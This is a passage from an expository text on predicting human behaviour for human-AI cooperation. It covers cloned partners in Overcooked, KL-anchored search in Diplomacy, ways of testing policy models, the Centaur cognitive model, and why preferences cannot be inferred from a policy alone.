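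The models had therefore learned something about the individuals that carried over to new opponents. But openings are a favourable test, because many players memorise them. Combining the two methods improved both measures, but Hanna tried this only after seeing the first results.

### Responding to a forecast

Suppose a colleague wants a lift from the commuter and has to wait beside one of the routes. If he uses the Boltzmann model, he waits on B, where he expects to meet her 69% of the time. If he uses the updated forecast, he waits on A, where he expects to meet her 75% of the time. Each choice is a best response to a model of her policy, but if she drives A by habit, he gets a lift only if he waits on A.

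Carroll and colleagues applied the same idea to Overcooked. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two cloned policies on separate halves of the data. They used one clone as a training partner and the other as a simulated person for testing. They treated the training partner's actions as part of the environment, then used reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, to find a policy that scored as high as possible alongside it.

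They compared this agent with others that had learned only by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Such training, known as *self-play*, has produced very strong programs for competitive games such as Go. When a program plans for the best possible opponent in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. But when a program plans for the best possible partner in a cooperative game, the partner's mistakes hurt both players.

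Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 4 to both players or start a joint plan worth 8 if the partner plays along and 1 if not. Copies of the agent always play along, so self-play favours the joint plan. With a person who plays along 30% of the time, the plan is worth 3.1 on average, so the agent should take the safe option.

Self-play agents in Overcooked also settled on arbitrary habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. The agent trained with a clone used both pots and more often adapted to the person's route.

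Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and gave each one type of agent as a partner in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than when its partner was the simulated person. In some kitchens, people scored higher with this agent than with another person. The agent did less well in the two kitchens where the clone was a very poor model of human play.

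Laidlaw and Dragan trained cooking partners in a similar way, using policies drawn at random from their distribution instead of a clone. These partners did consistently better than ones based on Boltzmann rationality, and approached the performance of a partner trained with a clone. But they cooked only with a simulated person, and Carroll and colleagues' results give reason to expect a smaller advantage with real people. Adapting to an individual had improved the distribution's predictions, but giving the partners a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference to their teamwork.

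### Exploiting mistakes in the model

A best response to a wrong model of a person can do worse than a less optimized policy. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that computed nearly optimal actions for a given partner policy. It did well when it had the simulated person's exact policy, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with one clone and played with the other, even though both clones had learned from people playing the same game.

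An optimising agent tends to find such mistakes. Suppose it can follow an ordinary plan worth 60 points or one of 100 unusual plans worth 50 points each. The human model values the ordinary plan correctly, because the data contain many similar situations. Its estimates for the unusual plans are too high or too low at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-looking unusual plan will then look worth about 75 points, so the agent will almost certainly choose an unusual plan and lose 10 points. The agent loses because it searches for the highest estimate, even though the model isn't biased towards unusual plans on average.

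An agent trained with cloned cooks could make this kind of mistake. The clones sometimes got stuck against a wall or another player, so Carroll and colleagues made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. The agent could learn to block a corridor and wait for the clone to wander off, but a person might stand there and wait for the agent to move.

One remedy is to collect new games between people and the current agent, retrain the clone and repeat. This is like DAgger, except that the corrections go into the partner model. Another is to train the agent with several human models, since a trick that works with one may fail with the others. The agent can also stay close to the way people play, which keeps it in situations where the human model was trained on more data.

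### Search with a human anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a way to do this. Let τ be a cloned human policy, which they call the anchor. Instead of maximising only the expected payoff u, a player maximises

u(π) − λ × KL(π‖τ), where KL(π‖τ) = sum over a of π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the price of moving away from human play. If the other players' policies are fixed and action a has an expected payoff of Q(a), the best policy is

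π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with beta equal to 1/λ, except that each action's weight is also multiplied by how often people choose it. An action that people never take keeps a probability of zero, however good it looks.

Suppose a player in a board game can support a neighbour, hold still or attack. People choose these moves 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and the moves' expected scores are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30 respectively.

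| λ | Support | Hold | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (human policy) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

At 0.1, the player mainly shifts some probability from the worst option to the best, as a slightly more careful human might. At 0.01, it attacks almost every time, which would be a bad mistake if the 0.30 came from an error in the model.

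When all the players choose like this, each player's payoffs also depend on the others' policies. The algorithm therefore repeatedly samples everyone's actions, updates the average payoffs and recalculates the policies. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the result approaches a quantal response equilibrium.

The search that chess programs commonly use has a similar anchor, with a setting that controls its strength. With a suitable setting, search raised the share of moves matched by the original Maia network from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900, and by a network for professional Go players from 57.8% to 58.5%. For players rated 1100 the gain was only 0.2 points, and too weak an anchor lowered accuracy from 51.1% to 47.4%. This helps to explain why the original Maia researchers had found that search made predictions worse, since they had used the settings of a standard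 engine, which is designed to win.

The searching versions also won more than 85% of their games against the clones they started from. Search can therefore make an agent both stronger and more human-like in these games, probably because the people it imitates also think ahead.

### Diplomacy

Chess involves no cooperation, so Jacob and colleagues also tested the method in Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their moves simultaneously. A player can use a unit to support someone else's attack or defence, and hardly anyone wins without such help. In the version the researchers used, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

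With λ at 0.1, the anchored search predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the clone. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and was about 6% better at predicting human moves. No setting clearly predicted human moves better than the clone did, unlike in chess and Go.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Diplodocus, which is built on this method. The players in its model have different values of λ, so some stay close to the cloned policy and others mostly pursue points. Diplodocus itself plays with a very low λ, so it nearly maximises its own score, but against a model of varied and fairly competent people.

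The researchers entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Two were versions of Diplodocus, one was a self-play agent called DORA, and one, called BRBot, was a best response to the cloned policy. Each agent played 50 games, each with six human players, and nobody knew which player was the agent. A player's score depends on their share of the supply centres, and the average over all seven players is 14.3%.

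| Agent | Score with people | Rank among 43 regular players | Score in games among programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% ± 1 |

The ranges are one standard error, and regular players are those with at least five games. The evidence against pure self-play is fairly strong, since Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. DORA's method had previously reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where nobody needs an ally, so its weakness here was probably in cooperating.

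The tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than a plain best response. Its lead of 3 or 4 points over BRBot is smaller than the standard error of the difference, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Diplodocus has a clear lead of about 10 points in games among programs, but programs may have weaknesses that people don't. Three expert players who reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

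Bakhtin and colleagues give a plausible reason for an advantage. The cloned policy blunders more often than people do, and an agent trained only against it can learn to count on those blunders. Players with a low λ rarely blunder, so a strategy that depends on blunders stops working against them.

### Varied partners instead of human data

If the danger is that an agent relies too much on one model of people, training it with many different partners might be enough, even if none of them imitates a person. Carroll and colleagues had considered a related explanation for their own results, that training with a clone may help only because it behaves less predictably than a self-play agent. They thought this unlikely, because their population-trained agents hadn't done any better with people than the self-play agents.

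In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed that a more varied population works much better. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could develop its own habits, and saved a copy of each at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end. This gave them 96 partners, ranging from novices to experts. They then trained another agent to learn a best response to the whole group. They call this method Fictitious Co-Play.

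In the study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with a random sequence of partners. Teams with the new agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a cloned human, and people preferred the new agent to all the others. Removing the novices (the early and halfway versions) from its training cut its team's deliveries with a cloned human from 10.6 soups to 4.7.

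This is good evidence that people can work well with an agent that has never learned from human behaviour. It is weaker evidence against using human data, because the rival's clone had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, much less data than in Carroll and colleagues' study. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining a varied population with human-like partners might work better than either alone. The scores also don't measure everything that matters to people. People clearly preferred the agent trained with a clone to one from an ordinary population, although the two delivered about the same number of soups.

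*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) also used varied partners, chosen for their different *conventions*, or ways of dividing the work and moving around each other. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people tried four agents, and only CoMeDi, the agent that used this method, scored higher than an expert human partner. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen.

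Training with varied partners can still leave an agent unprepared for people with different goals. Strouse and colleagues' partners differ in habits and skill, but they all pursue the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the game and describes a person who wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. It could have detected the problem by observing the person's choices, but its training had never given it a reason to respond to them. A varied population also can't replace a policy model for prediction, because it doesn't indicate which behaviour to expect from a given person.

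Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way for an AI system to help people without knowing what they want. The system starts from a model of how a person would act for each goal she might have. It estimates her chance C of reaching each goal, with a discount for delay, and tries to increase

log₂(sum of C² over all goals)

If she can reach any of four goals for certain, this is 2. If she has a 50% chance of reaching whichever one she chooses, it is 0. In the kitchen, such a system would have a reason to keep both soups possible. The proposal is theoretical, and it still depends on its model of the human. If the model wrongly assumes that she knows about a shortcut, the system may count goals she would never attain as within her reach.

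### When the person adapts too

In all these methods, the agent adjusts to people, but people also adjust to the agent. Carroll and colleagues noticed this in a cramped kitchen where the self-play agents always carried soup along the same path, even if someone was in the way. People learned to keep out of that path. The simulated person couldn't learn this, which may be one reason self-play agents did relatively better with real people than with the simulated one. When a clone is trained on games between two people, its training data also contains no examples of how people respond to an unfamiliar agent.

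Such learning complicates tests with people. Carroll and colleagues gave each person only one type of agent, so differences in skill between the groups add noise to the comparison. Strouse and colleagues had everyone play with every type, which removes those differences, but a person may do better with later partners just from practice, so the order has to vary. In *CooT* (2025), each person plays with seven agents in each of three kitchens, after a warm-up game that doesn't count.

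The colleague who wants a lift faces the same difficulty. Once the commuter has found him waiting on route A a few times, she may take A because he is there. His forecast will look increasingly accurate, but her trips will no longer show which way she would drive without him. If he works from home one day and she takes B, a model trained on those mornings will have predicted the wrong route because its state didn't include his presence.

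## Testing whether a policy model can be trusted

Checking the colleague's forecast against more similar mornings wouldn't have shown that it depended on his presence. Before relying on a policy, a modeller has to test it on data that differ from the fitting data in the ways that matter for its use.

### Five tests

Suppose a company has fitted a policy to a year of trips by 1,000 drivers in one city. It can test the policy in at least five ways, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest.

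| Test | Example | What it can reveal that the one before can't |
|---|---|---|
| New choices by known people | Trips from a month left out of the fitting | The policy has memorised chance details of the recorded trips |
| New people | 100 drivers left out of the fitting | It knows the habits of particular drivers but not what drivers have in common |
| New tasks | Another city | It relies on peculiarities of the first city's roads |
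| Rollouts | The policy chooses a month of trips, with its own earlier choices as the history | It needs a real driver's choices to stay on course |
| Changed incentives | A new toll on the fastest road | It has learned what drivers did but not how they respond when their reasons change |

A policy model can predict known people much better than new ones. If half the drivers always take one route and half always take another, a model given each driver's identity can predict known drivers perfectly, with a log loss of 0. For a new driver's first trip, the best it can do is give each route a 50% probability, which gives a log loss of 0.69.

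Rollouts are a different kind of test from those above, because the company can run them in a familiar city with familiar drivers. The company has to run them after the prediction tests because a model that predicts well can still produce bad rollouts, as happened with Kim and colleagues' cloned pedestrians. It also has to decide what to compare, such as how often drivers change route.

### How much of the predictable variation a model captures

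A log loss is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the choices are. Suppose the drivers choose between two routes in many different places, and a 50:50 guess has a log loss of 0.69. The company's model scores 0.60, which looks like a small improvement. But if 76% of drivers take the more popular route in each place, even someone who knew these percentages exactly would score 0.55. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define *completeness* as the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves:

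completeness = (naive loss − model's loss) / (naive loss − best achievable loss)

For the company's model this is (0.69 − 0.60)/(0.69 − 0.55), or 64%.

A lookup table can estimate the best achievable loss. If many people have answered the same question, the modeller can average most of the answers and use the average to predict the rest. This method makes no assumption about how people think. It was applied to 8,906 answers from 179 Zurich students, who had stated the guaranteed payment they considered equal in value to each of 50 gambles. The naive rule predicts that people value a gamble at its expected value.

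| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.8 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.7 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.4 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.6 | 100% |

Prospect theory still has a large error, but nearly all of it comes from students giving different answers to the same question. A better formula with the same inputs could hardly reduce that error. Better predictions would require more information, for example about each student.

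The lookup table needs many answers to each question, but a chess position or a moment in traffic may occur only once. In such cases, modellers often use a flexible machine-learning model as the benchmark, as Zhu and colleagues did for games. This tends to overstate completeness, because the benchmark's loss may be higher than the best achievable loss. If the best achievable loss in the route example were 0.50, the company's model would be only 47% complete.

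Completeness also depends on what the state includes. If the state omits the day of the week, the best possible forecast for the commuter with the nursery run is 60:40, with a log loss of 0.67. A model that gives this forecast is 100% complete, and the modeller can discover how much it misses only by adding the day to the state.

A model's completeness also depends on the problems used to test it. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the cognitive hierarchy model was 68% complete in games where no option was always worse than another, but 97% complete in games where the level-1 option was much better than the alternatives against a random opponent. A researcher could therefore make the same model look mediocre or nearly perfect by choosing different games.

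### Models that could fit anything

Prospect theory's 95% may mean that it describes how people value gambles, or that its formulas can fit almost any set of answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, distinguish the two by fitting the model to invented data. They generated 100 random sets of answers to the 25 gambles that involve gains. Each answer had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a clearly better gamble had to get a higher value. Apart from that, anything was allowed. A model's *restrictiveness* is the average, over these random data sets, of

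distance from the data to the model's best fit / distance from the data to the naive rule

A model that can fit everything scores 0, and a model that fits random data no better than the naive rule scores 1. When the predictions are probabilities, the distance is the KL divergence, which was also used to measure distance from the human anchor in Diplomacy.

Prospect theory's restrictiveness was only 0.29 because it was 71% complete on the random data. Its 95% completeness on real data is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Removing the parameter that bends the value function lowered completeness on the real data to 91% but raised restrictiveness to 0.49. The remaining two parameters, which shape how probabilities are weighted, therefore account for most of the theory's fit to real data. Expected utility had a restrictiveness of 0.81 but was only 18% complete on these gambles,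 so restrictiveness doesn't help if the restrictions are wrong.

A lookup table has a restrictiveness of 0, and a large neural network comes close. A network's fit to its training data is therefore no evidence that it has found a real pattern in the choices. Accurate prediction of held-out choices is evidence of one, because random choices would contain no pattern to learn. But a flexible model's accuracy on familiar problems gives us little reason to think the pattern also holds on other kinds of problems. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends the idea by lowering a theory's completeness score if the theory allows many parameter settings that predict badly, even if its best setting predicts well.

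### From one group to another

The more direct way to find out whether a model's structure holds elsewhere is to fit it in one setting and test it in another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using 44 groups of people's valuations of two-outcome gambles from 14 papers. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two "black-box" learners, which assume no economic theory: a random forest, which sorts the gambles into many small categories and predicts an average for each, and kernel regression, which averages the valuations of similar gambles.

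When the researchers fitted and tested the methods within the same group, the black boxes did slightly better in most groups. They then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, dividing its error by the lowest error that any method reached when fitted to the second group directly. A ratio of 1 means the method matched that lowest error. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest could transfer just as well as prospect theory but did much worse in its bad cases.

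The black boxes did worse mainly because the gambles changed, rather than the people. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had valued the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well. A random forest trained only on prizes up to $50 will value a $500 gamble like the largest gambles in its training data, whereas prospect theory's formulas apply to any prize. So although prospect theory is flexible enough to fit most answers to a fixed set of gambles, the way it relates one gamble's value to another's still carries over to new gambles.

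The result covers two fairly simple learners, one kind of question and rather small data sets, so it doesn't show that a black box trained on many kinds of problems would transfer badly.

A modeller can make this test harder by searching for new problems on which the model is likely to fail. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a study in which she and Drew Fudenberg trained an algorithm to predict where the level-1 model of play would go wrong. They generated new games that looked difficult for the level-1 model and recorded how people played them. The model predicted their choices badly, although it had predicted earlier experiments very well. The choices weren't random, and another model explained them better.

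### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns fitted to past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Predictions from past behaviour have the same problem whenever the reasons behind a choice change.

Suppose the commuter takes route A on four mornings, and then roadworks add ten minutes to it. A policy model whose state doesn't include roadworks keeps its updated forecast of a 75% chance of A, while the Boltzmann reward model's forecast drops to 0.2%.

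On the first morning, 75% may be the better forecast because she may not know about the roadworks. After a week of queues, 0.2% is probably closer, unless she has another reason to choose A, such as the bakery.

Adding roadworks to the state doesn't solve the problem if the record contains no mornings with roadworks. If the model keeps separate counts for each state and bases its first guess on travel times, it also predicts 0.2% for the first such morning.

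Lucas's remedy was to model the things that stay the same when government policy changes, such as people's tastes. A reward function can be one of those things, but it is only enough if the decision rule also stays the same. Zhu and colleagues found that how noisily people choose varies from game to game, so a beta fitted to a two-minute difference between routes may be wrong for a twelve-minute one. A driver who ignores small delays out of habit may start comparing routes when the delay becomes large.

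Testing for this requires data from before and after a change. Andrews and colleagues point out that their method for forecasting errors also works for policy changes if the modeller has many comparable before-and-after pairs. Such pairs are scarce. A thousand drivers who pass the same roadworks provide a lot of data, but only about one change.

### Centaur

Centaur is a policy model meant to predict behaviour in any psychological experiment that can be put into words. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 experiments into text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The state is the text of the instructions plus everything the participant has seen and done so far, and the action is the next response. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, added 0.15% more parameters, and trained the added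 parameters to predict the responses.

Centaur was tested on the 10% of participants kept for testing and on experiments that were not in its training data. One experiment replaced a familiar story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets. Another offered three options where a similar training experiment had two, and a third involved logical reasoning, which had been deliberately left out of the training data. The table shows log loss.

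| Test | Centaur | Llama without the added training | Model designed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted new participants' responses better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its log loss of 0.44 means it gave people's actual responses a geometric mean probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

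Some of the comparisons are less impressive than they look. In the experiment with three options, random guessing would give a loss of 1.10, so the specialised model was a weak baseline. Its parameters came from a two-option experiment, while Centaur's training data also included experiments with more than three options. In logical reasoning, Centaur's loss corresponds to a probability of only 19% for the actual response, and we can't tell how good that is without an estimate of the best achievable loss.

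Centaur can also adapt to each participant by reading their earlier answers, whereas the specialised models used one set of parameters for everyone. In two experiments, Centaur achieved a lower loss than Binz and colleagues had estimated was possible, because their estimate ignored each person's earlier answers. When they had Centaur predict each answer separately, it only matched the specialised models. So in these experiments, its advantage came from using the participant's earlier answers, not from a better account of the individual choice.

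In one study of four economic games, participants had to guess what other players would do. Playing the part of a participant, Centaur guessed human players' choices correctly 64% of the time and an artificial player's choices 35% of the time. People also found the artificial player harder to predict. The 64% is often quoted as Centaur's accuracy, but it measures only how well Centaur guessed human players' choices in this study. It equals the geometric average above by coincidence.

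### When Centaur acts by itself

Binz and colleagues also ran rollouts of Centaur. In the "horizon task", participants choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown average payouts, and get either one free choice or six. With six choices left, participants have more reason to try the less familiar machine, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8), and Binz and colleagues report that it explored uncertain options to a similar extent.

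Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran the same task and got a different result. People explored more when they had six choices, and chose the better machine more often as the choices ran out. Centaur showed neither pattern, although it predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model. The two teams looked at different statistics, and similar average earnings can come from different patterns of choices over time, but their conclusions about exploration are still hard to reconcile.

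Namazova and colleagues also used a task in which one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after 50 rounds. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the initially better machine to the end. Llama without Centaur's added training was worse at predicting single choices but adapted better to the swap. The study compared this behaviour with a simple learning model's, not people's, though people are known to switch within several rounds. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur predicted people less well than a specialised model did, and when it acted by itself it made far more errors than people do.

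One likely reason is that Centaur relies too heavily on the last choice, like the driving policy that repeats its previous action and never starts to brake. A real participant's history includes her switch, and the model can follow her from there. In a rollout, Centaur generates the choices itself, so it has no participant's switch to follow. Researchers who want to use Centaur to try out an experiment before recruiting people need accurate rollouts, so these results count heavily against that use, at least for tasks of this kind.

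### Removing the instructions

A model that has learned how people respond to a task should do much worse when its input doesn't show what the task is. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or deleted everything except the participant's responses.

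Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models in all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. When only the responses were left, it did so in two. It did best with the original text in every task, so it does use the context. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

The misleading instructions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the rest of the text showed a participant who often pressed another key. A sensible observer would soon conclude that this person wasn't following the instructions. Even with the instructions deleted, the text still described each choice and its payoff, which is enough to work out most of the task. The result with responses alone is stronger evidence. It suggests Centaur relies partly on regularities such as how often people repeat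 or alternate their answers. These regularities are real, and using them is legitimate when the aim is to predict the next response.

They become a problem when the incentives change. If an experimenter rewrites the instructions so that points cost money instead of earning it, people will try to avoid points. A model that makes little use of the instructions will predict the old behaviour, like the commuter's policy with no roadworks in its state. A stronger test would be to give the altered instructions to real participants and compare Centaur's forecasts with what they do.

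### Prediction without a theory

The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that the collected data are valuable but argues that Binz and colleagues never tested the model severely. It also objects that Centaur lacks basic human limits and so behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. More broadly, it argues that cognitive scientists want to explain behaviour, and that predicting it successfully doesn't explain it.

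The last objection matters more for some purposes than others. A company that wants to forecast choices in familiar settings, for example, may not need an explanation. The other two objections also apply to forecasting, because they concern what happens in unfamiliar settings.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a tool for finding theories, and give one example. People chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Under the first theory, people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this theory didn't. In these, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but a positive rating from a more reliable expert. A revised theory, in which people weigh both considerations together, fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and can be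 written in one line. In this case, a policy model that contained no theory helped researchers find one.

### Symptoms and likely causes

A failed test usually has more than one possible explanation. The causes below are the ones to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Good predictions for known people, poor ones for new people | The model has learned individual habits, or the sample of people was too narrow |
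| Good predictions for new people, poor ones for new tasks | The model has learned peculiarities of the old tasks and has no structure that links them to new ones |
| High completeness but a high log loss | The state leaves out something that affects the choice |
| A good fit to random data as well as real data | The model is too flexible for its fit to count as evidence |
| The most likely action is often right, but the log loss is high | The probabilities are too extreme |
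| Good predictions of single actions, unrealistic rollouts | Errors compound, or the model relies on the person's last action |
| The forecast stays the same when incentives or instructions change | The state leaves them out, or the model has learned to ignore them |

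## What a policy can reveal about preferences

A policy model that passed every test would predict what the commuter does in any situation, and a modeller might hope to work out from it what she wants. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a modeller with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The modeller only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano argues that even this remains wide open.

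### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why the policy alone isn't enough. They treat a decision rule p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair of a rule and a reward explains the known policy π if

p(R) = π

If p is the rule that returns π for every reward, then p(R) = π for any reward R, which completes the proof.

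Suppose the commuter takes route A on ordinary mornings and route B when roadworks add ten minutes to A. At least four pairs produce this policy.

| Decision rule | Reward | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best route | Minus travel time, plus a bonus of 6.5 minutes for the bakery on A | A short drive and a good bakery |
| Take A on ordinary mornings and B during roadworks, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Nothing |
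| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for A on ordinary mornings and for B during roadworks, 0 otherwise | To do exactly what she does |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for A on ordinary mornings and for B during roadworks, 0 otherwise | To do anything else |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last three "degenerate". In the second and third rows she never makes a mistake, and in the fourth she makes the worst possible choice every morning. The sensible pair in the first row also has an opposite, in which she hates bakeries and short drives and always takes the worst route.

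A helper that can't rule out any reward function for a person risks serving her badly whatever policy it follows. Suppose the helper chooses between two routes for her, and each is worth between −1 and 1. If it picks one outright, she could end up 2 points worse off than with the other. Tossing a coin lowers the largest expected loss to 1, which is the lowest the helper can guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

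### Why more observations don't help

When the modeller knows the decision rule, behaviour can determine the reward up to potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains this for a common model of noisy choice. Observing behaviour in other environments can narrow the reward down further, but may not help if the rule is unknown. If the commuter moves to another city, the rule that ignores rewards can be extended with a few more lines listing her choices there, and the greedy rule still fits if its reward function assigns a one to each of those choices.

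Predictive success is evidence about the policy, so it supports every pair that produces that policy equally. These degenerate pairs can't predict her choices in the new city before she makes them, which seems a good reason to reject them, but the modeller can turn any policy model that does predict those choices into a degenerate pair in the same way.

Asking her doesn't settle the question either, because her answer is also an action. If she says she likes the bakery, her answer fits the second row as another thing she does, and the fourth as the worst thing she could have said. To use her answer as evidence, the modeller has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so truthfully.

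### Why the shortest description doesn't help either

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Any pair gives the policy by applying the rule to the reward, and a short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. Therefore

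K(policy) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + a small constant

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + a small constant

If the shortest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and each of these steps takes 100, a degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The mirror image of a sensible pair is also nearly as short, since it only requires reversing two signs.

This result depends on the programming language. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be enormous. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their result only for languages in which the steps above are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

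The proof also leaves a gap, because a pair can be almost as short as another and still be much less probable. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so a sensible pair 200 bits shorter than the degenerate ones would be 2^200 times as probable as any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be longer than the degenerate ones. They state this as a conjecture and give three mostly qualitative arguments for it.

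One argument that a sensible pair of preferences and decision procedure takes a long description is that it has to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already contains such effects, so any full description of it has to include them, and the argument shows only that all the descriptions are long.

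They also argue that calling something a bias adds a judgement that the policy doesn't contain. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These results show that a sensible pair contains extra information, but a program can contain more information than its output and still be the shortest way to produce it. For example, a program that computes the positions of the planets from the law of gravitation is much shorter than a long table of those positions, even though the program contains the law and the table doesn't.

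The third argument is that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple way to separate human goals from human errors, without success. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the shortest description of something can be very hard to find.

The conjecture is still plausible. In his essay, Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a complicated mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution. If so, the shortest program that produces the commuter's behaviour probably has no separate parts for her goal and her decision rule, and separating them would take extra bits.

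The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false. A programmer who writes objectives as quantities to minimise would describe the commuter as minimising minutes. If we split that program into a reward and a decision rule, the reward increases with every minute on the road and the rule chooses the least rewarding route. The programmer's conventions may determine which version is a few bits shorter, and those conventions are not evidence of what the commuter wants.

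Penalising slow programs doesn't obviously help. The rule that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy rule is slower because it checks each action against the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can skip these checks if it can read the reward's code. Requiring the rule and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but a modeller could get around this by using the second row's pair in half of all situations and the third row's in the rest.

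### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the modeller needs *normative assumptions* about what kinds of reward are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The modeller can't get these assumptions from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

In the commuter's case, the modest assumption that nobody values extra minutes in traffic for their own sake rules out the mirror image of the sensible pair. It leaves open whether she takes A for the bakery or out of habit. The modeller might also assume that a choice is a mistake if she would change it after learning the travel times. But she might switch only because the question implied that she should, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the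 order of the questions.

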